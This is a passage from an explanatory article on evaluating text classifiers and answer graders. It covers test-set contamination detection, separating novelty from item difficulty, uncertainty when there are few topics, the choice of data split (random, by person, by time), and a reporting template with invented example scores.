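- *LLM Dataset Inference* compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model has certainly not seen. It combines several measures of how predictable the model finds each text, and tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar.
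- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* is for cases where no such unseen texts exist. It has another language model write them.
- *CoDeC* puts another example from the same dataset in front of each text. The example usually makes an unfamiliar text easier to predict, but helps less, or even interferes, if the model has already trained on the dataset.

The first method was right in 28 of 32 cases when tested on parts of a corpus whose training and test portions are known. CoDeC reported contamination in all 32, although half were test portions that the models had not trained on. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right in 12, probably because a benchmark is too small to train the other model to write convincing substitutes.

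The most accurate method is especially hard to use on held-out topics because it needs unseen texts from the same distribution as the suspect texts. Zarzecki and colleagues found that, with this method, an ordinary difference between the training and test portions can be misread as a sign of training. A test set of new topics differs from the rest of its dataset by design, so comparing it with another topic could produce a false alarm or hide real contamination.

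These three methods also need the probabilities a model assigns to words, which commercial services often don't supply. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapt the idea behind CoDeC to use only the model's output. At 16 positions in each text, they check whether adding three similar documents changes the model's next word from right to wrong or the reverse. On 11 open models, the method separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.95. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so the difference in date may have helped. Lau and colleagues call their results on commercial models mainly exploratory.

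Even a reliable detector of memorised items wouldn't recover the score that an uncontaminated model would have had. Suppose a test has 70 easy items and 30 hard ones, and without memorisation the model can answer 56 of the easy items and 6 of the hard ones. Its true accuracy is 62%. If it has memorised all the hard items, it scores 86%. Dropping those items leaves 56 out of 70, or 80%, which is still far too high because only easy items remain.

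Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers of language models deliberately add some test items to the training data and record which ones. These items show how memorisation looks in that model. The corrected score then averages the following over all items:

P(memorised) × P(correct without memorising) + (1 − P(memorised)) × observed result

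In the example, perfect estimates of both probabilities would give (56 + 6)/100, the true 62%. Real estimates are much weaker for items the model saw only once. In tests on models with known contamination, detectors had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.56 for these items, and at least 0.98 for items repeated 64 times or more.

Only the developer of the language model can use this method. Someone who builds a classifier on another company's model has to rely on new or private test data, or on the developer's records of the training data.

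## Whether a drop comes from novelty, harder items or too few topics

A classifier may score 75% on held-out answers and 65% on held-out topics because it depends on what it learned about its training topics. Alternatively, the answers in the new topics may be harder to grade, or the test may cover so few topics that a ten-point gap could be due to chance.

Separating novelty from difficulty takes a third score, on the same new-topic items, from a classifier that had those topics in its training data. The gap then has two parts:

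*known* − *new* = (*seen* − *new*) + (*known* − *seen*)

*Known* is the score on held-out answers, *new* is the score on items from held-out topics, and *seen* is the score on those same items once their topics are in training. If *known* is 75%, *new* is 65% and *seen* is 72%, novelty accounts for seven points of the ten-point drop and harder items for three.

### Testing the same items with and without their topic

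*WILDS*, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, is a collection of datasets whose test data come from new sources, such as new hospitals or new reviewers. To show that a change of source lowers the score, Koh and colleagues use in-distribution comparisons, in which the training data include the source of the test data. Applied to topics, three of these comparisons are:

| Comparison | Training data | Test data |
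|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | training topics | other texts on the training topics |
| Mixed-to-test | training topics and test topics | test topics |
| Test-to-test | test topics only | test topics |

Train-to-train gives *known*. It takes the least work, but it can't rule out harder test items as the cause of a drop. Mixed-to-test gives *seen* and keeps the test items fixed. Test-to-test also keeps them fixed, but it needs enough labelled texts on the test topics to train a classifier from them alone.

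Reuver and colleagues tested a word-count model on abortion, one of eight topics in the UKP stance corpus. The model scored 0.132 higher after training on 2,827 sentences about abortion than after training on 15,514 sentences about the other seven topics. Abortion may still be a hard topic, but that can't explain a difference between two test scores on the same topic.

A mixed-to-test comparison needs more care with the amount of data. Adding the abortion sentences to the other seven topics enlarges the training set by 18%, to 18,341 sentences, and the extra data alone might improve the score. To match the size of the seven-topic set, a developer can remove 2,827 sentences at random from the enlarged set and train on the remaining 15,514. The developer can then test both classifiers on the same 787 sentences about abortion. Waldis and colleagues apply the same idea to all eight topics at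 once with their matched folds.

### Checks that need no retraining

Comparing label frequencies requires only a count of the labels, or sometimes just the published scores. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had three language models grade 996 answers from SciEntsBank. GPT's grades matched the official label, correct or incorrect, for 84.5% of them. Its precision and recall were both 0.692, which, combined with the accuracy, implies that about 25% of the answers were correct, compared with 42% in the full test data. A rule that always answers "incorrect" would be right about 75% of the time on the 996 answers but 58% of the time on the full set, so the 84.5% isn't comparable with accuracies from the official test sets. GPT's AUROC of 0.909 is safer to compare because it doesn't depend on the share of correct answers.

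A developer can also run a classifier that never trained on any of the questions, usually a language model that gets only instructions. Every test set is equally new to it, so any difference between its scores comes from the items or from chance. If a trained grader falls from 75% to 65% and the untrained one from 80% to 77%, difficulty probably accounts for about three of the ten points. This assumes that harder items lower both graders' scores by the same amount, and that the untrained model hasn't seen any of the test data elsewhere.

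Sun and colleagues nearly ran this check on ALICE, their German benchmark. Llama 3.2 3B, their best fine-tuned model for grading whether an answer is correct, had a macro-F1 of 76.7 on held-out answers and 69.5 on held-out questions. They also prompted GPT-5 mini, which had no training on the benchmark, and it scored 66.1 on the held-out questions, but they didn't test it on the held-out answers. A score of about 66 on those answers would suggest that the held-out questions are no harder and that the fine-tuned model's loss comes from novelty, while a score of 73 would suggest that nearly all of the loss comes from difficulty.

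The two ALICE test sets also differ in their mix of subjects. Mathematics makes up 6% of the held-out answers and 16% of the answers to held-out questions, while physics makes up 29% and 15%. If one subject is harder to grade than another, this difference alone will change the overall score. Scoring each subject separately and giving it the same weight in both test sets would remove that effect, but not the effect of differences between questions within a subject.

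### Difficulty in the SciEntsBank test sets

In SciEntsBank, label frequencies are similar across the three test sets, for the finer labels as well as for "correct". Partially correct answers make up 21% of the held-out answers, 24% of the answers to held-out questions and 22% of the answers in held-out topics. Irrelevant answers make up 25%, 26% and 27%, respectively.

The word-overlap baseline is less clear. The table gives its macro-F1, from the results of Dzikovska and colleagues.

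| Number of labels | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Three | 0.405 | 0.390 | 0.416 |
| Five | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.311 |

With two labels, the baseline scores higher on held-out questions than on held-out answers, and higher still on held-out topics, so the new questions and topics were not clearly harder. With five labels, its score falls by 0.046 on held-out questions and by 0.064 on held-out topics. Telling a partially correct answer from an irrelevant one may be harder for the new questions, even if telling correct from incorrect is not. But the baseline also learned from the training answers how much overlap to expect for each label, so some of its drop may come from novelty. Either way, a difficulty effect of this size explains only a small part of the worst losses. ETS2, the system that relied most on question-specific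 wording, lost 0.307 on held-out questions with five labels.

Wang and Ormerod measured a version of the *seen* score when they added graded test answers to Claude 3 Haiku's examples. The table shows Haiku's percentage accuracy with three labels.

| Source of the graded examples | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| The training data | 73.1 | 68.8 |
| 20% of the same test set | 76.3 | 78.8 |

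Haiku's accuracy on the ordinary held-out answers was 76.5% with examples from the training data. When it was also given graded answers to the new questions, it did about as well on held-out questions and slightly better on held-out topics. The new topics therefore don't seem to be harder for a grader that has examples of how people marked them, and novelty can account for the whole gap. A larger supply of examples doesn't explain the result, since a fifth of the held-out-topic set is about 910 answers, or 300 per module, while the training data have about 410 per module.

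Wang and Ormerod scored Haiku only on the test answers they had not moved into the database, so the last row covers slightly different items from the other rows. The examples also answer the same questions being tested, so the comparison measures the novelty of question and topic together. Isolating the effect of topic would require examples from other questions in the same three modules.

Haiku, given no examples, was 4.2 points less accurate on held-out topics than on held-out questions, so missing training data can't explain the difference. Some of the new topics may require more knowledge of how the original markers applied the labels, or the difference may be chance. The comparison lacks Haiku's accuracy without examples on held-out answers.

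### Scores from models with no training on the questions

Other researchers have tested models on SciEntsBank without training them on it, but they usually pool the three test sets. In *Performance of the Pre-Trained Large Language Model GPT-4*, Kortemeyer (2023) had GPT-4 grade all the test answers. He did not separate the sets because every item was "unseen" by a model he had not trained. GPT-4's F1 was 0.744 with two labels, and its weighted F1 was 0.729 with three. He compares these figures with other systems' scores on each of the three sets, although 78% of the pooled answers come from held-out topics.

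The 0.744 is also the F1 score for the label "correct" alone, while the competition results average F1 over both labels (macro-F1). GPT-4's precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 80% and a macro-F1 of about 0.79, so it did better against the 2013 systems than his comparison suggests.

Separate scores would be a useful measure of difficulty for the same reason that Kortemeyer pooled the sets. He released his data, and the original files record which set each question belongs to, so anyone could calculate the separate scores without running GPT-4 again. The same applies to the language models that Seuti and Ray Choudhury prompted for their benchmark, which also treats SciEntsBank as a single test set.

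A more precise measure would combine many untrained models. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, prompted 17 open models to grade SciEntsBank answers with five labels. They then fitted a model from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the language models take the place of the students, and each answer to be graded is an item:

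P(model *i* grades answer *j* correctly) = σ(θ*ᵢ* − *bⱼ* + *uᵢ,q*)

The ability of model *i* is θ*ᵢ*, the difficulty of the answer is *bⱼ*, and *uᵢ,q* allows for model *i* being unusually good or bad on question *q*. For each question, the *u* terms average zero over the 17 models, so if all the models find a question hard, that difficulty goes into *b*. Averaging *b* over the answers in each test set would show directly whether the new questions and topics are harder, but Cong and colleagues don't make this comparison. When they fitted the statistical model separately to each half of the graders, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.79. The estimates are therefore noisy for single answers but good enough for averages over hundreds.

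In their study, the share of the reference answer's words that a student used had a correlation of only −0.20 with difficulty, so a word-overlap baseline may miss much of what makes an answer hard for a language model. Even graders with similar overall scores lost accuracy at different rates as the answers became harder, so subtracting an untrained model's drop from a trained one's is only a rough correction.

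### Disagreement over the labels

A topic can also be hard because people disagree about the right labels. In the UKP corpus, the agreement between experts and crowdworkers varies widely by topic. Reuver and colleagues quote Cohen's kappa from the corpus's creators. It is 0.889 for school uniforms, 0.576 for the death penalty, and 0.72 on average. Kappa corrects the observed agreement *p*ₒ for the agreement *p*ₑ that two people would reach by chance:

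κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

If experts and crowdworkers both use the three labels as often as they appear in the corpus, chance agreement is about 0.43 for the death penalty and 0.42 for school uniforms. With these kappas, the two groups would then give the same label to 76% of sentences on the death penalty and 94% on school uniforms. An expert scored against the crowd's labels would therefore appear 18 percentage points less accurate on the death penalty than on school uniforms, even though neither topic is unfamiliar to the expert.

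BERT-base's macro-F1 is also about 12 points lower on the death penalty than on school uniforms. Disagreement over the labels could explain much of that gap, so the lower score alone doesn't show a failure to transfer. But 76% is not a strict ceiling, because a classifier trained on the crowd's labels can learn the crowd's habits and match those labels better than an expert does. If it learns those habits only for its training topics, disagreement will lower its score more on a new topic.

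In SciEntsBank, label quality differs between the training and test data. The organisers used rules written for each question to convert an older, more detailed set of labels, then corrected the results. One organiser rechecked every test answer by hand, but they lacked the resources to recheck the training data. Since they rechecked all three test sets, this shouldn't favour one over another. However, some of what a classifier learns about a known question may come from labelling mistakes.

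Item response models can help find wrongly labelled answers. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank answers, the five models that Cong and colleagues examine most closely were right between 2% and 17% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing among five labels. This is partly because Cong and colleagues used the same models' errors to identify the hardest answers. But some of these answers may have the wrong label, and a person could recheck those where most models gave the same label and the annotators gave a different one.

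### How few topics make a score uncertain

The usual standard error of an accuracy assumes that every answer is an independent draw. Answers in the same topic aren't independent, because a grader that misgrades one is more likely to misgrade others. The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance of the accuracy.

Suppose a test has *n* answers in equal groups of *m*. Score each answer 1 if the classifier grades it correctly and 0 if not, and let *p* be the accuracy. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two scores from the same group have correlation ρ, while scores from different groups are independent. The variance of the average score is the sum of all variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, and each answer has *m* − 1 others in its group, so

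Var(average) = [*n* *p*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*m* − 1) ρ *p*(1 − *p*)] / *n*² = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The last bracket is the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

SciEntsBank's held-out topics have 4,562 answers in three science modules, so *m* is about 1,521 if the modules are the same size. If ρ is 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 1,520 × 0.02, or about 31, and the 4,562 answers are equivalent to about 145 independent ones. At an assumed accuracy of 70%, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval then extends about 7 points on each side, which is larger than many of the differences between systems on this test set.

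Even a correlation of 0.02 means that accuracy varies across topics with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 6.5 points. BERT-base's scores on the eight UKP topics vary by about as much, though they are macro-F1 rather than accuracy. More answers from the same three modules would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below 6.5/√3, or 3.7 points. If the same number of answers came from 30 modules, the standard error would be 1.4 points. Modules of unequal size make the problem worse, because the largest then dominates the average.

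The same calculation applies to questions. ALICE has 470 answers to held-out physics questions, but they cover only two questions. With a ρ of 0.05, the answers are worth about 37 independent ones, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 7.5 points.

In practice, one has to estimate the variation between topics from the test itself. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models with grouped questions, such as several about one passage. The calculation subtracts the average score from each item's score, adds up the results within each group, squares the group totals, adds the squares, divides by the square of the number of items and takes the square root. Miller found that on some popular tests the clustered standard error was more than three times as large as the usual one.

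Suppose a grader has accuracies of 62%, 70% and 78% on three equally large modules. The clustered standard error is 3.8 points, which is too small because the formula measures variation around an average calculated from the same few modules. Correcting for that raises the standard error to 4.6 points. The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because three modules give a very uncertain estimate of how much accuracy varies between topics. The *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 4.3. With both corrections, the 95% interval runs from 50% to 90%.

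Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova replied to this kind of method in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025). They argue that standard errors based on the central limit theorem understate the uncertainty of small tests, and they recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones. For a claim about new topics, the number of topics has to be large, and hardly any text classification dataset has a few hundred.

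### Resampling whole topics

Formulas for the standard error are awkward for macro-F1 and AUROC, which are not averages of separate item scores. A bootstrap by group works for any score:

1. Draw as many topics as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so that some topics appear twice and others not at all.
2. Pool all the answers from the drawn topics and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

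Resampling single answers instead of whole groups would treat the answers within a group as independent. Kirin measured how much a language model's internal activations improve on simpler features, such as an answer's length, for predicting whether the answer is correct. It resampled whole questions. On 170 logic questions, the activations added 0.141 to AUROC, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 more questions, they added 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157. The second estimate is smaller but is much better evidence of a gain, because its interval lies further from zero.

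With three topics, the bootstrap interval is not useful. Only 27 ordered draws of three topics are possible, and one of them, or 3.7%, picks the lowest-scoring topic three times. The bottom 2.5% of the resampled scores therefore all equal that topic's score, and the same holds at the top. In the example with accuracies of 62%, 70% and 78%, the "95% interval" is the range from 62% to 78%. If the topics are independent draws, all three fall on the same side of the population median with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so the range contains that median only 75% of the time.

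Eight topics, as in the UKP corpus, allow 6,435 different combinations, which avoids this problem. The intervals will still be somewhat too narrow, because eight topics rarely include the extremes. With three topics, printing the three scores is more informative than printing an interval.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same topics

Fewer topics are enough to show that one classifier is better than another, because both are tested on the same topics. If a topic is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Reuver and colleagues' BERT-base outscores their word-count model by an average of 0.097 across the eight UKP topics. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives this lead a standard error of 0.042. Calculating the standard error from the eight per-topic differences instead gives 0.029 and a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.16.

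BERT-base's lead on marijuana legalisation is so large that it widens the interval. A sign test avoids this by counting only which model is ahead on each topic. BERT-base is ahead on all eight, and if the models were equally good, one of them would win all eight only 2 times in 256. These calculations treat the eight differences as independent, which is not quite true because any two of the leave-one-topic-out classifiers share most of their training topics.

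A bootstrap can also pair the scores of two classifiers by scoring both on every resample, as Kirin did. The scores behind the generalisation gap can be paired too, if each topic is scored once as a known topic and once as a new one. SciEntsBank's held-out answers and held-out topics come from different questions, so their scores can't be paired this way.

Three topics are too few even for a paired test. Dzikovska and colleagues compared the SemEval systems with approximate randomisation, which randomly swaps two systems' outputs many times and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Researchers usually swap single answers, which tests only whether one system is better on these three modules. Swapping whole modules would test whether it would also be better on new ones, but three modules allow only eight patterns of swaps. Even if one system wins on all three,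 the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six topics.

Psychologists have argued over the same issue since 1973, when Herbert Clark published *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Researchers studying how people read words would test a sample of people on a short list of words. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words, so a significant effect might hold only for the words on the list. Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about a language should treat the words as a random sample too.

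The test he recommended combines two statistics. *F*₁ measures the effect against the variation between people, and *F*₂ measures it against the variation between words:

min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂)

Min *F*′ is always smaller than both *F*₁ and *F*₂, so an effect has to be consistent over both people and words to produce a large value. If *F*₁ is 9 and *F*₂ is 4, min *F*′ is 2.8.

Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that psychologists were applying Clark's advice too mechanically. If an experiment matches the words across conditions, or rotates the same words through every condition, differences between words don't favour any condition, and an ordinary test can be enough. Since then, many researchers have moved to mixed-effects models, which estimate variation between people and between words together.

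Testing two classifiers on the same answers resembles the experiments that Raaijmakers and colleagues defend, since neither classifier gets easier items. But one classifier's lead can still vary by topic. BERT-base's lead, for example, ranges from 0.015 on gun control to 0.284 on marijuana legalisation. Clark's argument therefore still holds for anyone who wants to know which classifier will do better on a new topic, because they have to account for this variation. A school that will grade only the three tested modules can ignore this variation.

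## Choosing a split and reporting it honestly

### Random splits and their critics

The same classifier can have several defensible test scores, depending on the split, so researchers have argued over which split should be the default. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) argued for random splits over fixed ones. Researchers had long compared part-of-speech taggers on one fixed split of *Wall Street Journal* text. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that the field had overfitted to its test set, since few papers are published unless they report a better score on it.

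Gorman and Bedrick retrained six part-of-speech taggers on the fixed split and on 20 random ones. On the fixed split, the Stanford tagger was significantly more accurate than LAPOS (97.35% against 97.22%). It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits, and it was worse on two. Most of the other rankings held up. Gorman and Bedrick recommend using repeated random splits, with a correction for the number of tests, before calling a system the best.

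They also found slightly higher accuracy on the random splits, probably because they had shuffled single sentences. In the fixed split, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the test set, while shuffling tends to spread an article's vocabulary across the training and test sets. Each article is a group, so a random split of its sentences resembles a test on held-out answers.

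Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits overstate performance on new text. They compared random splits with fresh samples that users would expect a system to handle, such as articles from another news agency or the next day's tweets. They also made two deliberately hard splits. One puts the longest sentences in the test set, and the "adversarial" split makes the test texts as different from the training texts as possible. The table shows the share of a simple baseline's errors that each system removed, calculated as (*p* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *p* is the system's score and *b* is the baseline's.

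| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a sentence's words from its representation | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
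| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including one that uses a different score. Harder splits do not give a safe lower bound. The adversarial split overestimated performance on four of the seven tasks and underestimated it on the other three, and testing on the longest sentences gave higher scores than the random split for emojis and news.

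Random splits can also favour the wrong system. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one layer from their part-of-speech tagger, its score fell from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but rose from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text. They recommend several independently collected test sets or, if that is not feasible, several biased splits.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Gorman and Bedrick asked whether one system reliably beats another on the same kind of text, while Søgaard and colleagues asked how well a system will do on the next batch. Repeated random splits that keep each article whole would still protect against a lucky test set, and would remove the advantage a system gets when the training and test sets share articles. They wouldn't measure the effect of moving to another news agency, where the annotators may also be different.

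### Splitting by record or by patient

Medical researchers had a similar argument about data from phones and wearable sensors, which supply many records per person. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, trained a classifier to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. When they split the records at random, its error was about 2%, however many people were in the data. When they held out all the records from some people, the error was 27% with two people in the data and about 7% with 30.

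Saeb and colleagues also reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from such data, and found that 28 had split by record. Their median reported error was 5.6%, against 13.0% for papers that split by person. This comparison is rough because the papers studied different problems. In a simulation where the true error on new people was known, splitting by person gave a much closer estimate of it than splitting by record.

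Max Little, who reviewed the paper, explains his objections in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). People can differ so much that holding one out gives the training and test data different distributions. The classifier may then underfit, and estimates from few people vary widely. Splitting by person also leaves other shortcuts. If all the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a classifier can still succeed by detecting age. Little suggests running both splits, treating an unexpected difference between their results as a warning, and fixing its cause.

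The warnings about age and small samples are sound. The fall in error from 27% to 7% as people were added suggests that a classifier trained on one or two people does underfit. But a clinic that diagnoses new patients faces the same mismatch, because those patients also differ from everyone in the training data. Removing it would make the test less relevant to the clinic. Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, argued that the intended use should determine the split. Diagnosing new patients calls for holding out people, and following known patients calls for holding out their later measurements.

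*Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation predicts long term survival in Gottingen minipigs* (2021) recommends, as a compromise, splitting the data both by record and by subject, and treating the first score as an overestimate and the second as an underestimate. This is reasonable for predictions about new subjects when there are few subjects to learn from. But for a school that repeats the same exam, the score on held-out answers is not an overestimate.

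### Code lines and the hardest split

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter within one dataset. Gurov predicted how soon developers would remove lines of code from 120 software projects. He scored the model by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that it ranks in the right order, so chance is 0.5. A "commit" is a set of changes that a developer saves together.

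| How training and test lines were separated | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By commit or directory | about 0.75 |
| By time, training on the past | 0.72 |
| By repository (whole projects) | lowest |

Lines from the same commit share context and often have the same outcome, and a split by file puts them in both training and test data. The features contained only what was known when each line was written, so the high score did not come from later information.

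A tool that predicts removals in existing projects can learn from their past, so training on earlier data and testing on later data matches its use. The split by repository is harder, but it measures how well the model transfers to projects outside its training data, which a company needs to know if it sells the tool to new customers.

Even the right kind of split needs repeating. The 0.72 comes from one six-month test period. Testing forward in time over five periods gave scores from 0.55 to 0.72, with an average of 0.63 in one sample of lines and 0.67 in another. Part of the 0.72 also comes from differences between projects, since the score was only 0.61 when Gurov compared lines within the same project.

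There is also no single "hardest" score to report. *Splytters* (2026), a Python library with 31 ways of splitting data, includes a demonstration on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, in which the same type of classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones.

### Matching the split to the use

| Use | What will be new | Main test |
|---|---|---|
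| A fixed exam | answers, and usually students | held-out answers, with whole students held out if possible |
| A growing question bank | questions in known topics | held-out questions, preferably the newest ones |
| A new subject | a topic and all its questions | held-out topics, with a score for each |
| A monitor facing unknown inputs | unknown, and likely to change | several held-out topics and datasets, then a labelled sample of real inputs |

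If the data have dates, testing on the latest answers or questions also captures gradual changes in students, teaching and marking. A growing question bank may need two scores, one on held-out questions and one on held-out answers. A new question has no graded answers at first, so the score on held-out questions applies. Teachers may grade some answers within a week, and once they do, the score on held-out answers is also relevant.

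A monitor is the hardest case because its developer can't list the inputs in advance. For example, a probe that checks a language model's answers for errors will be used on subjects its training data didn't cover as well as ones it did. An average over the available test sets is a poor guide unless those sets resemble real traffic, so the developer should also report results for the worst topic and dataset. Adversarial splits can help find weak spots. After release, the developer can estimate performance directly by labelling a random sample of real inputs, and should update the estimate as the inputs change.

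### A reporting template

Suppose a developer has built a grader that labels science answers correct or incorrect. The data and scores below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | schools that reuse old questions, add new ones and sometimes add topics |
| All data | 8,000 answers to 160 questions in 16 topics, with 50 answers per question |
| Training data | 2,800 answers to 80 questions in ten topics |
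| Development set | 400 other answers to the same 80 questions, used to choose all settings |
| Held-out answers | 800 further answers to the same 80 questions |
| Held-out questions | 1,000 answers to 20 other questions in the same ten topics |
| Held-out topics | 3,000 answers to 60 questions in the other six topics |
| Duplicates | 6% of held-out answers exactly match a training answer, and under 1% in the other two test sets; kept because future students will also repeat common answers |
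| Overlap between groups | students may appear in both training and test data because the answers are anonymous; magnetism (held out) resembles electricity (training) |
| Pretraining exposure | the underlying language model has probably read about all 16 topics; the student answers were never online |
| Not tested | other languages, age groups and marking schemes |

The scores need their own table, with the claim that each one supports.

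| | Held-out answers | Held-out questions | Held-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | 79% | 71% |
| 95% interval | 86–90% | 75–83% | 61–81% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| Word-overlap baseline | 68% | 67% | 67% |
| Claim supported | new answers to these 80 questions | new questions in these ten topics | new science topics from similar schools, marked in the same way |

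The six topic scores are 82% for magnetism, 78% for sound, 74% for weather, 70% for plants, 65% for cells and 57% for rocks. The 61–81% interval is wide despite the 3,000 answers because it reflects the variation among these topics. The magnetism score may be higher because the topic is similar to electricity, and without it the average is 69%. The word-overlap baseline's score hardly changes between test sets, which suggests that harder items don't explain most of the drop.

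### Summaries and averages

It would be misleading to summarize these results as "The grader marks unseen science answers with 88% accuracy." The figure is correct and the grader had not seen those answers, but it had trained on other answers to every question. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes this kind of error, in which researchers report a correct accuracy but exaggerate where and when a model will work. "Up to 82% on new topics" would also be misleading, because 82% is only the best of six results.

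An accurate summary gives the result for each split: "The grader correctly marked 88% of new answers to questions it had trained on, 79% of answers to new questions in the same topics, and 71% of answers in six new topics, where its accuracy ranged from 57% to 82% depending on the topic."

Combining the three scores hides what a school needs to know, and the result depends on arbitrary weights. Pooling all 4,800 test answers gives 75.5%, while averaging the three percentages gives 79.3%. If the developer had collected half as many answers on the new topics, and the grader's accuracy on them were the same, the pooled score would rise to 77.5% without any change in the grader.

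The weights can also determine which grader looks better. Suppose a second grader scores 80% on held-out answers, 79% on held-out questions and 77% on held-out topics.

| Weights | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each test set | 79.3% | 78.7% |
| Equal weight for each test answer | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Expected use: 70% known questions, 25% new questions, 5% new topics | 84.9% | 79.6% |

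Only the last row estimates what a school would experience, provided its forecast is right. The second grader is the better choice for a school that mainly adds topics. Reporting separate scores instead of a single average lets each school do its own calculation.

### Existing reporting standards

Two general schemes cover parts of this template. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) introduced the GenBench evaluation card, a small grid on which researchers mark the motivation for a test, the type of generalisation, the type and source of the data shift, and the stage of training at which the shift occurs. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for researchers who use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its contents.

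| Part of the template | GenBench card | REFORMS |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use or population | broad motivation | yes |
| What was held out | broad type of shift | yes |
| Number of groups | no | sample size, but no separate item for groups |
| Score for every split and topic | no | no separate item |
| Choice of settings | no | yes |
| Baselines | no | yes |
| Intervals | no | yes |
| Duplicates and related examples | no | yes |
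| Pretraining exposure | whether the shift involves pretraining data | no separate item |
| Where the results may not hold | no | yes |

The card is quick to fill in but too coarse to replace the template. Held-out questions and held-out topics could easily get the same marks, and Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't record how large a shift is. Their terms also need care, because they use "label shift" for what others call concept shift.

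The card does make researchers state why they ran a test. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and found that over 20% of the studies with a practical motivation used artificially divided or fully generated data. They question how much such results can show about practical use. They also label studies "assumed shift" if they claim to test generalisation without checking how the test data differ from the training data. Such studies had become more common, probably because large pretraining collections are hard to inspect.

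REFORMS is closer to a full report. Its items on the target population and on whether the data represent that population lead directly to the choice of split. A text classification paper could use it and also report the number of groups, the separate scores and the pretraining exposure.

Gurov's 2026 checklist for studies of code fills some of these gaps. Gurov recommends reporting scores within each project, the spread over several test periods, and the largest project's share of the test set. In one of Gurov's tests, a single project supplied 37.5% of the removed lines.

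Recent medical reviews show why papers still need to state how they split their data. *Artificial intelligence for sleep-disordered breathing* (2026) covers 218 studies and records whether each divided its data by participant or by segment of a recording. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* (2026) describes two studies that split pooled observations at random, one that held out whole participants, and one that used cross-validation without reporting whether it kept participants separate. Readers of the last study can't tell whether its score applies to new patients or only to new measurements of the same patients.
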